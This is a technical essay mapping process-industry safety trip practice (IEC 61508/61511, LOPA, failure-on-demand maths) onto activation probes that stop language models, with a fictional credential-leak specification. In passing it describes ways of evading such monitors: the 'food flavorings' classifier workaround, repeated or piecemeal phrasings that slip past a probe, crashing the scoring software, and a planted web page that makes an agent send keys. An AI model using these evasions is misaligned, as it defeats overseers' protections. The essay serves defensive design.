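# Designing trips that read a language model's internal state, using safety instrumented system practice

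## What a safety instrumented system is, and what an internal-state trip is

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a set of instruments that monitors an industrial process for a dangerous condition and, if it occurs, brings the process to a safe state without waiting for a person. Refineries and chemical plants have relied on these systems for decades. Each has sensors, a logic solver (the controller that determines whether to shut down the process) and final elements, usually valves, that carry out the shutdown. Engineers call the automatic shutdown a trip and use the same word for the mechanism that performs it.

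Some developers of large language models now run a similar safeguard. To produce each word, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A small classifier can read those numbers and interrupt the model when they resemble the ones that accompany dangerous requests. This mechanism is called an internal-state trip, and the model it protects against is called the guarded model. Process engineers have a settled practice for specifying, testing and maintaining trips. Only part of this practice carries over to language models, for reasons that start with the components.

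### A tank, a switch and a valve

For example, a pipeline might fill a depot tank with petrol. A gauge measures the level, and the ordinary control system closes the inlet valve when the tank reaches its working limit. If the gauge sticks at two-thirds full, the control system leaves the valve open and the petrol keeps rising. A high-level switch with its own wiring sits some way above the working limit. When the petrol reaches it, the switch changes state, and the logic solver detects the change and cuts the power to a second valve in the inlet line. A spring then closes that valve, which stops the filling before the tank is full.

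This second chain does not depend on the gauge. The textbook chapter *Safety instrumented functions and systems* describes the logic solver of an SIS as separate from the regular control system, but it allows the final element to be either a dedicated on/off valve or a solenoid that forces the ordinary control valve shut. Using the solenoid avoids the need for a second valve, but if the control valve jams open, both the control system and the trip fail.

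Fuel depots did not always have such a chain. On 11 December 2005, explosions and fires struck the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, England. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) called for automatic overfill prevention "physically and electrically separate and independent from the tank gauging system". The board described this as a significantly higher standard than the sector generally had. An earlier task group of industry and regulators had stopped short of recommending automatic systems.

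A demand is a situation in which the trip should act, which here means a stuck gauge and rising petrol. A dangerous failure is a fault that would stop the trip from acting on a demand, such as a frozen switch or a seized valve. Until there is a demand, a failed trip looks the same as a working one, so plants run proof tests, which are periodic checks for faults that nothing else would reveal. A false trip, also called a spurious trip, happens when the trip acts without a demand. In this example, the valve shuts on a tank with plenty of room, and the depot loses a delivery.

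Designers can trade one error for the other. *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*, from HSE, the British safety regulator, concerns a type of level switch that normally works in "de-energise" mode, in which current flows while all is well and its loss causes the trip. A cut wire then stops the filling, when it could otherwise have disabled the protection. The alert adds that the switch protects the tank only if someone has installed and tested it correctly.

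An independent protection layer is a safeguard that works regardless of what started the problem and whether other safeguards work. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* explains that in layers of protection analysis, a common method of adding up safeguards, only independent layers earn credit for reducing risk, and that a safeguard may qualify for one scenario but not another. For example, a high-level trip that took its reading from the tank's ordinary gauge might earn credit if the problem was an operator forgetting to stop a delivery, but it would earn none if the problem was a stuck gauge.

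### IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out this practice. IEC 61508, the general standard, covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. According to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), every safety requirement under the standard has two components: what the safety function must do and how reliably it must do it. The reliability component is a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands of tolerable failure, with SIL 4 the strictest.

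IEC 61511 adapts the general standard to the process industries, which include oil and gas, chemical and drug manufacture, paper mills, food and drink plants, and non-nuclear power stations (IEC, 2017). The standard covers an SIS from the first hazard assessment through design, operation and modification to decommissioning, and it applies to every device from sensor to final element. According to its introduction, an inherently safe process is usually the best protection, and protective systems, such as trips, address the risk that remains.

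IEC 61511 covers application programs written in the restricted languages of plant controllers, and refers developers who use general-purpose languages to the software part of IEC 61508. The software around a language model is written in general-purpose languages, and a chatbot is not a process plant in any case. On a strict reading, designers would therefore start from IEC 61508 and treat IEC 61511 as a pattern to copy.

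### Activations and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and these vectors are called activations. Each layer updates the vectors, drawing on those of other tokens in the text. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

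A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, read activations from one layer in the middle of the model. The simplest probe they describe multiplies each token's vector x by a fixed vector of weights w, averages over the n tokens, and compares the result with a threshold τ:

score = σ( (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ + b ), and the safeguard acts if score > τ

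Here b is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers fit w and b to prompts labelled harmful or harmless. The model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is this small sum.

Opinions differ on what such a score contains. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* likens the signal to the model's gut intuitions and reports that the probe and an external classifier each caught things the other missed. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a fixed model's activations are a deterministic function of the input, so someone with the whole input and unlimited computation could judge the danger at least as well without them. On this argument, a probe has no access to a hidden fact about intent, but it uses little computation to read something that would otherwise take a lot of work to extract from the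 text. That saving matters a great deal for a safeguard that must check every request.

These probes already run in production. Kramár, Engels and colleagues report that Google has deployed them against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. At Anthropic, a linear probe screened all traffic in a system that ran for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Two designs, part by part

An internal-state trip can take two forms. In the first, a separate probe reads the model's activations and ordinary software stops the generation. In the second, called circuit-breaker training, developers train the guarded model so that its own computation breaks down when it starts to produce something harmful, and the output degenerates into useless text. This second form has no external mechanism, because the safeguard is in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets.

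| | Fuel tank | Separate probe | Circuit-breaker training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | Gauge and inlet valve | The model's trained refusals | The model's trained refusals |
| Sensor | High-level switch | Activations at a chosen layer, and the probe that scores them | No separate part: the model's weights respond to harmful content |
| Logic | Logic solver | Threshold, and any rule for combining scores | No separate part, and no threshold to adjust afterwards |
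| Final element | Shut-off valve | Code that halts generation | The same weights, whose output becomes unusable |
| Dangerous failure | The valve stays open as the tank overflows | Harmful text reaches the user | Harmful text comes out intact |
| False trip | The valve shuts on a tank with room | A harmless request gets no answer | A harmless request gets a garbled answer |

In the row for ordinary control, developers train models to refuse harmful requests. This training corresponds to the tank gauge and its valve, and it is usually enough. Kramár and colleagues justify their probes by pointing out that current training methods are not robust enough to be the only safeguard. A demand on the trip is therefore a harmful request that gets past the refusals.

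The separate probe is a good match because an engineer can swap the probe, move the threshold or test the halting code without touching the rest. The logic may also have more than one stage. In Anthropic's system, the probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage, which combines the probe with a classifier and makes the final judgment. A mistaken flag from the first stage uses some computation, but it becomes a false trip only if the second stage also flags the exchange.

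Circuit-breaker training fits this scheme badly because it merges the sensor, logic solver and final element into one set of weights, so nobody can test them separately. Calling it inherent safety, which IEC prefers to a trip, would be generous. Inherent safety removes the hazard itself, as when a plant stops storing petrol. In *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety*, Koelemij (2026), who has more than 45 years' experience in process automation, counts safety fine-tuning among behavioural controls, which constrain what a model does but leave its underlying capability in place. Circuit-breaker training is a kind of fine-tuning, so the objection seems to apply, and a model whose harmful answers become incoherent may still hold the knowledge behind them.

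### Where the comparison is close, and what strains it

An internal-state trip follows the same sequence of sensing, deciding and acting as a safety instrumented system. The distinction between failing to act when needed and acting when not needed also carries over, as does the practice of specifying a function and its required reliability before building anything. A tank trip may go years without a demand, while a trip on a public chatbot is likely to face them daily, but this is only a difference of degree. Three differences are more fundamental: an adversary chooses the inputs, the failures are mostly systematic, and the sensor consists of the guarded system's own computation.

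Unlike the petrol that a level switch measures, the users of a language model include people who look for the sensor's weaknesses, and who can rephrase and try again. Koelemij makes the same distinction, writing that process safety engineers traditionally deal with accidental failure but now have to ask whether someone could deliberately induce an automated system to make unsafe decisions while it appears to work normally. The standards also address attacks, and the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 added requirements for security risk assessment. A plant can try to keep intruders away from its instruments, but a chatbot's attackers are its users, and the text they type in ordinary use reaches the sensor. Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's output. Kramár and colleagues are less hopeful, and concede that their techniques do not significantly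 reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Control Global's *The ins and outs of safety integrity level reliability calculations* describes how engineers estimate failure rates from groups of similar instruments in service, assuming that failures arrive at random and at a constant rate. A probe is arithmetic and does not wear out, so if it misses a certain phrasing once, it will miss it every time, on every server that runs it. Such failures are called systematic. They are built in by design, specification or training, and they recur whenever the same conditions do. Kramár and colleagues found one when probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Process engineers know systematic failures well, and the Control Global article warns against using random-failure calculations to hide them, because testing more often does not help with a fault that the test cannot detect.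 Systematic failures matter in aviation too. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, attribute all modern aircraft accidents that stem from the engineering process to inadequate safety requirements, and none to a failure to build what the specification called for. Language-model trips differ from those in older industries because they lack the large random component that makes the standard calculations worth doing.

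An internal-state trip differs most from a conventional trip in its sensor. A level switch in a petrol tank measures the hazard itself, because petrol at that height is about to overflow, and the switch is independent of the petrol. A probe measures something statistically correlated with the hazard, and all of the probe's input comes from the model it guards, so changing the model also changes the sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby instead favour simple external guards that sense a few approximate values, just as a handful of temperatures, pressures and flows is enough to protect a reactor without intrusive monitoring of the core. They also note that AI developers mostly mitigate risk by adjusting the model, and compare this to "the fox guarding the henhouse". The criticism applies directly to circuit-breaker training and less directly to a separate probe.

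A partial reply to these objections is that nobody has found a way to measure harmful text as directly as a thermometer measures temperature. The obvious external value to measure is the model's output, but Anthropic's testers got past classifiers by having the model write "food flavorings" when it meant chemical reagents. In such cases an internal reading may be better, as long as nobody mistakes it for an independent one.

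### What others have published

No published work appears to apply IEC 61508 or IEC 61511 to a mechanism that interrupts a language model because of its activations. Literature searches up to December 2026 found only related work.

*OperAItor* (2026) is the closest work in vocabulary. In it, AI agents run a simulated chemical plant behind a simulated SIS of eleven interlocks. For example, when the reactor reaches 348 kelvin, an interlock stops the heating and starts emergency cooling, and it resets only when the temperature drops below 345 kelvin. The agents cannot change the trip thresholds or bypass the interlocks. This is good process-safety practice, but the interlocks protect a reactor, and no instrument reads the agents' activations. The interlocks are also based on the benchmark's needs rather than on a formal hazard study or SIL determination.

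A technical report from ISO/IEC (2024), TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. An internal-state trip that uses a probe combines the first two cases, because the safety function contains a learned component and guards an AI system. A successor series, TS 22440, is in preparation, and its volume of worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026. An earlier paper, *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), argues that a learned component can have a SIL, because hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box anyway. That argument settles how to set the target SIL, but not how to show that a trained probe meets it.

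Among AI researchers, Gao comes closest to working like a process engineer. Gao insists that an operator deploys a score together with a threshold and a rule for combining readings, and that all three need to be validated together before anyone calls them an alarm. The methods are statistical, and mainly use calibration data to control error rates. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, addresses a problem familiar in refineries by deriving a limit on the protection that several stacked detectors can give when one cause may disable them all.

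The gap extends beyond trips. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that most AI-specific risk standards predate today's general-purpose models, and that emerging safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) points to an underlying problem: AI developers have benchmarks but lack the years or decades of failure records and the detailed causal process models that safety engineers usually have.

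## Specifying the trip

IEC 61511 requires a safety requirements specification, which sets out what the trip must do and how reliably, before anyone designs the trip. Engineers later check the finished system against this document, so a mistake in it can pass every test. HSE traced 34 control-system incidents to their primary causes and attributed 44% to inadequate specification and 20% to changes after commissioning, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, but HSE's *Out of control* (2003) includes it unchanged and says its lessons still hold.

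The main example from here on is a service that runs AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task by making tool calls, which are requests for software to do something, such as open a file or send a message. The service runs 1,000,000 tasks a month, with 20 tool calls each. Without a trip, the agent would send credentials (passwords or access keys) to an outside address in 50 of those tasks. At most 1 in 100 of those leaks may get through. All figures for the service, here and below, are fictional.

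### What the specification contains

The first edition of the standard listed 27 items (IEC, 2003). The 2016 edition, which IEC (2026) still lists with its 2017 amendment, has 29. About ten of them matter most for an internal-state trip, and the petrol tank example shows why each is included.

The specification starts with the hazard because the rest depends on it. For example, a level switch suits an overflowing tank but not a leaking pipe. The specification then names the measured variable, here the petrol level, and the trip point. The trip point must be above any level that normal filling reaches, or the valve would shut during ordinary deliveries. It must also be far enough below the rim for the valve to close in time, even if the switch reads a little low.

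The safe state is the condition in which the hazard can no longer develop. For the tank, this means the inlet valve is closed to the tightness given in the specification. In the Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast, Ed Marszal, a member of the IEC 61511 committee, advises engineers to list only the "minimum and sufficient" actions. Shutting down a fired heater, for example, usually involves closing two fuel valves and opening a bleed valve between them. Only closing the fuel valves prevents an explosion, so opening the bleed valve does not belong in the safety function. Each extra action can fail, which makes the reliability target harder to meet.

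IEC also asks designers to list any states that are safe on their own but dangerous when they occur together. One vessel can safely vent to a flare, but ten venting at once may overload it. An agent service could overload its human reviewers in the same way if every trip sends them a task and a single malicious web page trips thousands of tasks in an afternoon.

The required PFD (probability of failure on demand) is best stated with the expected demand rate, because missing 1 demand in 100 may be tolerable if demands come once a decade but not if they come daily. Marszal recommends leaving demand rates out of the specification and referring to the hazard analysis, since equipment vendors don't need them and copies go out of date. This advice is sensible for a valve but less convincing for a probe, because its developers need to know what the demands look like to collect training and test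 data.

The specification needs a limit on false trips because a trip that fires on every input has a PFD of zero, so it would meet the reliability target despite being useless.

The remaining items cover bypassing and resetting the trip. Maintenance staff sometimes need to bypass a trip to test it, so the specification states who may bypass it and how the bypass ends. Reset rules prevent the plant from restarting by itself. If the valve reopened as soon as the petrol dropped below the switch, the tank would start to fill again with its gauge still stuck. Unless the specification says otherwise, IEC requires the process to stay in the safe state until someone resets the trip.

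Loss of power or signal needs its own entry because some devices, unlike a de-energise switch, don't trip when their current stops. For these devices, IEC requires a way to detect the loss and a backup supply. If a test finds a dangerous fault in a part that has no duplicate, and the trip handles only occasional demands, the plant can either go to the safe state or repair the part within a set time while other measures provide at least as much risk reduction.

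### How much risk reduction to require

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) can also set the required PFD. The analyst estimates how often each cause of an accident occurs, then multiplies by the probability of any other conditions the accident requires and by the PFD of each existing safeguard, counting only independent ones. The sum over all causes is the expected accident frequency. If it is above the target, the new trip needs a PFD low enough to bring it down to the target.

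Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through a tank that receives 50 deliveries a year. Operators direct the petrol to the wrong tank in 1 delivery out of 200, or 0.25 times a year. An overflow causes a major explosion only if the air is calm (probability 0.03) and the vapour ignites late (0.8). Three existing safeguards each fail 1 time in 10: a level alarm, a check by a second operator, and a trip that does not meet IEC 61511. The frequency of explosions from this cause is

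0.25 × 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 6 × 10⁻⁶ a year

The target is 10⁻⁷ a year, so this cause alone requires a further PFD of 10⁻⁷ / (6 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.017. This is in the SIL 1 band (0.01 to 0.1). But the tank has five such causes, including a stuck gauge, which also disables the alarm. Together they come to 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which requires a PFD of about 0.0046, in the stricter SIL 2 band. Chambers, who has reviewed such studies for HSE, reports seeing many that considered only one cause.

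The agent service's 50 leaks a month already account for the model's own refusals. The target is 0.5 a month, so the required PFD is 0.5 / 50 = 0.01. If a separate filter on outgoing traffic stopped 9 in 10 leaks regardless of what the trip did, the trip would need a PFD of only 0.1.

Chambers's warning about multiple causes applies here too. Some leaks would come from instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, and others from the agent's own mistakes, such as pasting a configuration file into a support ticket. Suppose that mistakes caused 10 of the 50 leaks and that the probe detected only planted instructions. Even if it detected all of them, at least 10 leaks a month would get through, which is 20 times the allowance.

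To earn credit, a safeguard must be effective and auditable as well as independent. After the Buncefield explosion, the Process Safety Leadership Group, a body of industry and regulators, set out these requirements in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). To be effective, a safeguard must detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time. A level sensor with an alarm is therefore only part of a layer, as is a probe that writes its scores to a log.

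LOPA multiplies failure probabilities because any one layer is enough to stop the accident. The "layers" in proposals for AI agents do not always work this way. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers: one checks an agent's plan against the user's intent and the rules, another checks whether the agent may act in its surroundings, and the third controls its movements. Each deals with a different danger, so all three must hold. If each holds with probability 0.99, the probability that all three hold is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − 3 × 0.01 = 0.97, which is lower than for any single layer.

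HSE's *Control systems* uses PFD for systems that face no more than one demand a year, and dangerous failures per hour for busier ones. The agent service has 600 demands a year, so the trip's target PFD of 0.01 does not place it on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If each leak counts as a dangerous failure, the permitted 6 a year come to about 7 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, while SIL 1, the lowest band, allows at most 10⁻⁵. A trip that met its target would therefore miss SIL 1 by a factor of about 70, so the specification should state the miss rate and claim no SIL.

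### How long there is to act

IEC 61511 requires a trip to bring the process to a safe state within the process safety time, which is the time from a failure to the accident it would cause if the trip did not act.

The definition has a flaw, which Marszal illustrates on the Kenexis podcast with a reactor whose cooling pump stops. Coolant keeps flowing for a while, then the reactor slowly warms, and minutes may pass before the thermometer reaches the trip point. The trip cannot act during that time. The committee therefore plans to switch to the maximum equipment response time in the next edition. This limit starts when the sensor can detect the danger. Marszal would also divide this time among the components. A typical budget of 10 seconds gives 1 second each to the sensor and the logic solver, and 8 to the valve, which closes at roughly an inch a second.

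An agent's process safety time is naturally measured in tokens and tool calls. Suppose an agent's eighth tool call fetches a web page with planted instructions to send the service's keys elsewhere, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The agent opens the key file with call 11 and sends the keys with call 12. The process safety time runs from the page's arrival to the dispatch of call 12, and the agent writes four calls in that time.

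| The activations first show the danger when the model... | What remains before the keys leave |
|---|---|
| reads the planted page | Four calls to write |
| starts the request to open the key file | Two calls to write |
| starts the outgoing message | One call, perhaps 60 tokens |

The specification has to assume the shortest case, in which the keys are already in the agent's working text and the next call could send them.

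In most language models, each token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, which limits how early a signal can appear. If the credentials come before the malicious page in the text, the activations at the credentials' positions cannot reflect what the page says. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), a study of probes for stolen credentials, therefore looks for signals that do not depend on those positions but still appear before the agent's first word of output.

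An early signal may also indicate something different from a late one. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a probe that detects exposure, which is when an agent has encountered planted instructions. An exposed agent may still ignore them. Tripping on exposure leaves more time to respond, but it also stops tasks that would have ended harmlessly.

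A probe easily keeps up with generation in wall-clock time. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) ran in under 1 millisecond, while typical generation takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. By contrast, the monitor in *AgentWatcher* (2026) takes around 10 seconds to reason about each case.

Unlike a reactor, software can wait. A gateway between the agent and the outside world can hold a finished tool call until the check is done, so a slow check delays the call but still finishes before the call runs. Ten seconds on each of 20 calls would add more than three minutes to every task, and a month of the service's tasks would need more than six years of checking time. AgentWatcher recommends running its check only on high-risk calls. Holding tool calls also doesn't help with text that appears on the user's screen as the model writes it, because the user may read it before the check finishes.

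### Gao's eight fields

Gao's Operational Validity Contract, published in October 2026, is the closest equivalent to a safety requirements specification for activation monitors. It has eight fields, and a claim about a monitor holds only for the values entered in them.

| Field | What it fixes | Nearest item in an SIS specification |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The property or event that the score should predict | Hazard |
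| Observability | The text and system information available at that moment to a rival monitor that cannot read activations | None |
| Identity | The items, such as user tasks, that must not appear in both training and test data | None |
| Timing | When the monitor reads the score, relative to the action | Response time, in part |
| Unit | What an alarm counts against: a request, an attempt or a whole task | The basis for demand and false-trip rates |
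| Comparator | The rival monitor's features, model, data and computing power | None |
| Calibration | The independent data and the rule that fix the threshold | Trip point |
| Cost | Delay, memory, review work and losses from intervening | False-trip limit, in part |

The three fields with no counterpart in the IEC list are there because a probe, unlike a level switch, is trained on examples. An engineer specifying a probe has to check whether the test data also appeared in the training data, and whether a simpler method could have produced the same readings from other information. An engineer who copied the IEC list would miss these checks.

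The gaps in the contract are larger. It has no field for the safe state, bypass, reset, or what happens when the score fails to arrive. It also has no separate field for the required PFD, although Gao set a minimum detection rate before examining each monitor's performance at its threshold. The cost field covers losses from intervening, but Gao did not measure those losses.

These omissions follow from the contract's purpose. Gao presents it as a way to determine the strongest claim an evaluation supports, and explicitly not as a safety case or permission to deploy. A monitor could satisfy all eight fields without being connected to anything. For a working trip, the contract is best used to supplement the IEC list by covering the learned component.

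### A specification for the credential-leak trip

The following specification combines the two for the fictional service. Later choices of threshold, safe state and bypass procedure could change several entries.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An agent sends credentials to an address outside the customer's systems, whether whole, encoded or in pieces |
| Sources of demand | Instructions planted in material the agent reads; the agent's own mistakes |
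| Demand rate | 50 tasks a month out of 1,000,000 |
| Required PFD | At most 0.01 per task across all sources, or one leak every two months |
| Measured variable | A probe's score for each tool call, from the activations at the tokens of that call |
| Trip point | A threshold fixed on tasks that played no part in training the probe |
| Safe state | The outgoing call has not left, and the task can make no further calls |
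| Response time | The gateway holds each outgoing call until the score arrives, for up to 100 milliseconds |
| False trips | At most 1,000 tasks a month, or 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss of signal | A missing, late or invalid score causes a trip |
| Reset | A person reviews the task and restarts it from a point before the suspect text; the agent cannot reset the trip |
| Bypass | Two named people may authorise one for up to an hour, with an alarm showing; meanwhile, calls may go only to approved addresses |
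| Manual trip | An operator can stop one task or all tasks without relying on the probe |

The hazard entry includes piecemeal leaks because an agent could send a key a few characters at a time, in calls that each look harmless. Caught in the Act(ivation) proposes a running total of leaked information for this reason. A probe that scores each call separately may not meet the requirement.

The agent's reset entry follows the same reasoning as the tank's. The planted instructions remain in the agent's working text after a trip, so an agent that simply resumed would face the same demand again.

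At the limit on false trips, reviewers would receive about 33 harmless tasks a day. The limit applies per task, which the designer must state in Gao's unit field. Each task has 20 calls, so the probe may wrongly flag only about 1 call in 20,000, assuming that each false trip comes from a single call.

That limit conflicts with the entry for loss of signal. The service starts nearly 1,400 tasks an hour. If the scoring software stopped working and every task tried to make an outgoing call, the service would use up its monthly allowance of 1,000 false trips in about 43 minutes. Letting calls through during an outage would solve this, but an attacker could then bypass the trip by crashing the scoring software. The operator could instead pause tasks during an outage and count them separately from false trips, or pay for a second copy of the scoring software.

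## Calculating how often a trip fails when it is needed

A level switch that passed its last proof test may have seized since then, and nobody will know until the next test or overflow. Process engineers estimate this risk from how often the device fails in a hidden way and how often someone tests it. The resulting formula works well for switches and valves, but it leaves out most of the risk for a probe that reads a language model's internal state.

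### One device, tested once a year

Let λ be the rate of hidden dangerous failures per hour and T the number of hours between proof tests. Assume that λ is constant, that every test finds any such failure, and that repairs take no time. If the device passed a test at time 0, the probability that it has failed by time t is

PFD(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

The approximation is good while λT is below about 0.1, according to Control Global. The probability rises in nearly a straight line, from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. A demand could come at any point on that line, so engineers take the average:

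PFDavg = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

The device fails in a given interval with probability λT, and the failure stays hidden for half the interval on average.

Suppose λ is 0.000001 per hour, or one hidden failure in about 114 years of service. With a test every year, T is 8,760 hours and

PFDavg = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

The device would miss about 1 demand in 230. Monthly tests would bring this down to 1 in 2,700.

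Because the result is an average, a device can meet its target over the year even if its probability of failure exceeds that target in the last months before a test, as Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010) point out in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*. If λ were twice as high, the average would be 0.0088, but the probability just before the test would be about 0.017.

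A complete trip fails if its sensor, logic solver or final element fails, so engineers add the three PFDs. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, use hypothetical but realistic rates: 10⁻⁶ per hour for a pressure transmitter, 10⁻⁷ for a logic solver and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for a valve. With yearly tests the total is 0.018, and the valve accounts for nearly three quarters of it. (Duplicate sensors or valves need a different formula, which has to allow for common causes.)

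IEC 61508 divides the probability of failure on demand (PFD) into four bands. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists them with the matching risk reduction, which is 1 divided by the PFD. The last column of the table applies to systems that have to act more often.

| SIL | PFDavg, low demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, high demand or continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
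| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The single device at 0.0044 is in the SIL 2 band, while the three-part trip at 0.018 only reaches SIL 1.

### When demands come more than once a year

A safety function is in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year, and in high-demand mode if they come more often. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives the household smoke alarm as an example of low demand. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* classifies railway signalling as continuous.

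When demands occur more than once a year, IEC 61508 replaces the PFD with the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, or PFH. If demands are frequent, one soon occurs after the device fails. The resulting accident exposes the fault and someone repairs it, so each failure causes about one accident and the accident rate is roughly λ. For a single channel, the PFH equals λ and does not depend on the test interval.

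The two measures agree when there are two demands per test interval. With D demands an hour, the low-demand formula gives D × λT/2 accidents an hour, which equals λ when D = 2/T. The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 had a second boundary at this point, according to Lundteigen and colleagues. Only the boundary at one demand a year remains, and Lundteigen and Rausand ask why it is there, since the PFD also works somewhat above it. IEC 61511 allows either measure in high-demand mode without explaining how to choose.

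Lundteigen and colleagues consider a valve that has to open when pressure builds up in a flare drum, with a mechanical relief device as backup. According to a PFD calculation, keeping the accident rate at its target requires about 4 proof tests a year if there are 2 demands, and 36 if there are 20. Nobody would test a valve that often, and the tests would wear it out. The whitepaper suggests counting successful responses to real demands as tests.

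The fictional agent service, with 600 demands a year, fits neither set of bands. But multiplying its demand rate by the PFD still gives the leak rate: 50 demands a month × 0.01 = 0.5 leaks a month.

When missed demands go unnoticed, the right calculation is the demand rate times the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), however often the trip is needed. The per-hour measure works less well here because it assumes that the first missed demand exposes the fault, and an agent can send a key to a stranger without anyone noticing. Suppose the code that halts tool calls is needed 600 times a year and fails silently at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and only a yearly test would reveal the failure. If each failure caused one leak, as the per-hour measure assumes, there would be fewer than 0.01 leaks a year. But a fault that lasted six months would let through 300 leaks. The average PFD is 0.0044,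 so the long-run average is 600 × 0.0044 ≈ 2.6 leaks a year.

### Random and systematic failure

The formula λT/2 applies to a device that works at first and later breaks. IEC 61508 calls this a random failure, meaning one that happens at an unpredictable time because something has degraded. Systematic failures are built in and persist until someone changes the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures. Hauge and colleagues give the example of a valve whose actuator is too weak. The valve closes in every routine test but stays open in an emergency, when the process pressure pushes against it.

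Engineers do not always agree on whether a failure is random or systematic. For *Random vs. Systematic*, exida, a firm that collects failure data from plants and manufacturers, asked 54 people to classify 16 failures. They were not unanimous on any of them.

IEC 61508 requires a calculation only for random hardware failures and relies on good procedures to limit systematic ones. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that safety standards set no probability targets for software because software does not fail at random, but argues that systematic faults still add to the overall failure rate. Learned components are likely to contain such faults, so developers should estimate how often real inputs will trigger them.

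A probe is a fixed calculation, so its misses are almost entirely systematic, and running the same proof test every day instead of every year would not make them less frequent. If the probe cannot detect a key written backwards, for example, a test helps only when it includes such a key and someone then retrains the probe.

It may seem odd to give a deterministic device a probability of failure at all. The randomness comes from the demands. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) starts from an operational profile, which assigns each possible input its probability of turning up in service. Adding up the probabilities of all the inputs that a network gets wrong gives its generalisation error, which in that setting equals the PFD. A trip needs a narrower version, because false trips are a separate matter:

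m = the sum of P(x | demand) over every dangerous input x that the probe misses

The value of m therefore depends on the mix of demands as well as on the probe. Suppose the service's probe misses 1 in 200 leaks that come from planted instructions (40 a month) and 1 in 20 that come from the agent's own mistakes (10 a month). Then

m = 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.014

or 0.7 leaks a month. If attackers doubled their efforts, there would be 80 planted demands a month and m would fall to 0.01, which looks like an improvement. But the number of leaks would rise to 0.9 a month. A measured miss rate means little without the mix of demands behind it.

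An average miss rate also hides the fact that the same failure can be repeated. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) models a learned detector of signs in images as if it failed at random from one image to the next, but acknowledges that the detector is deterministic and, in the worst case, gets a whole sequence of images wrong. An attacker can cause that worst case deliberately by finding a phrasing that gets past the probe and sending it a hundred times, which makes the miss rate for that attacker 1.

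### Splitting the PFD in two

A more useful calculation for an internal-state trip separates what a healthy detector misses from the time when the detector is not healthy:

PFD = m + (1 − m)a

Here m is the miss rate of a healthy detector, and a is the share of time it is stale or out of service. A detector is stale if the guarded model has changed since the probe was trained and the probe no longer reads it properly. The formula counts every demand during that time as a miss and assumes that demands are no more likely then than at other times. The formula is original to this reference and does not come from any standard.

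Hauge and colleagues provide a close precedent. They add a term to the PFD for "test independent failures", which only a real demand reveals, such as the weak actuator, and an optional term for known downtime. In a plant, these terms are usually corrections to λT/2. For a probe, m is likely to be the larger part of the PFD.

Among plant sensors, gas detectors come closest to having a high m. A technical report from the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2018) cites eight years of HSE data on hydrocarbon releases, in which the effective detection rate was about 60%. Okoh, in *Gas Detection for Offshore Application*, cites a similar finding that installed detectors missed 44% of gas releases and 38% of the major ones. Ventilation and equipment layout make it hard to predict where gas will go, so it may never reach a working detector.

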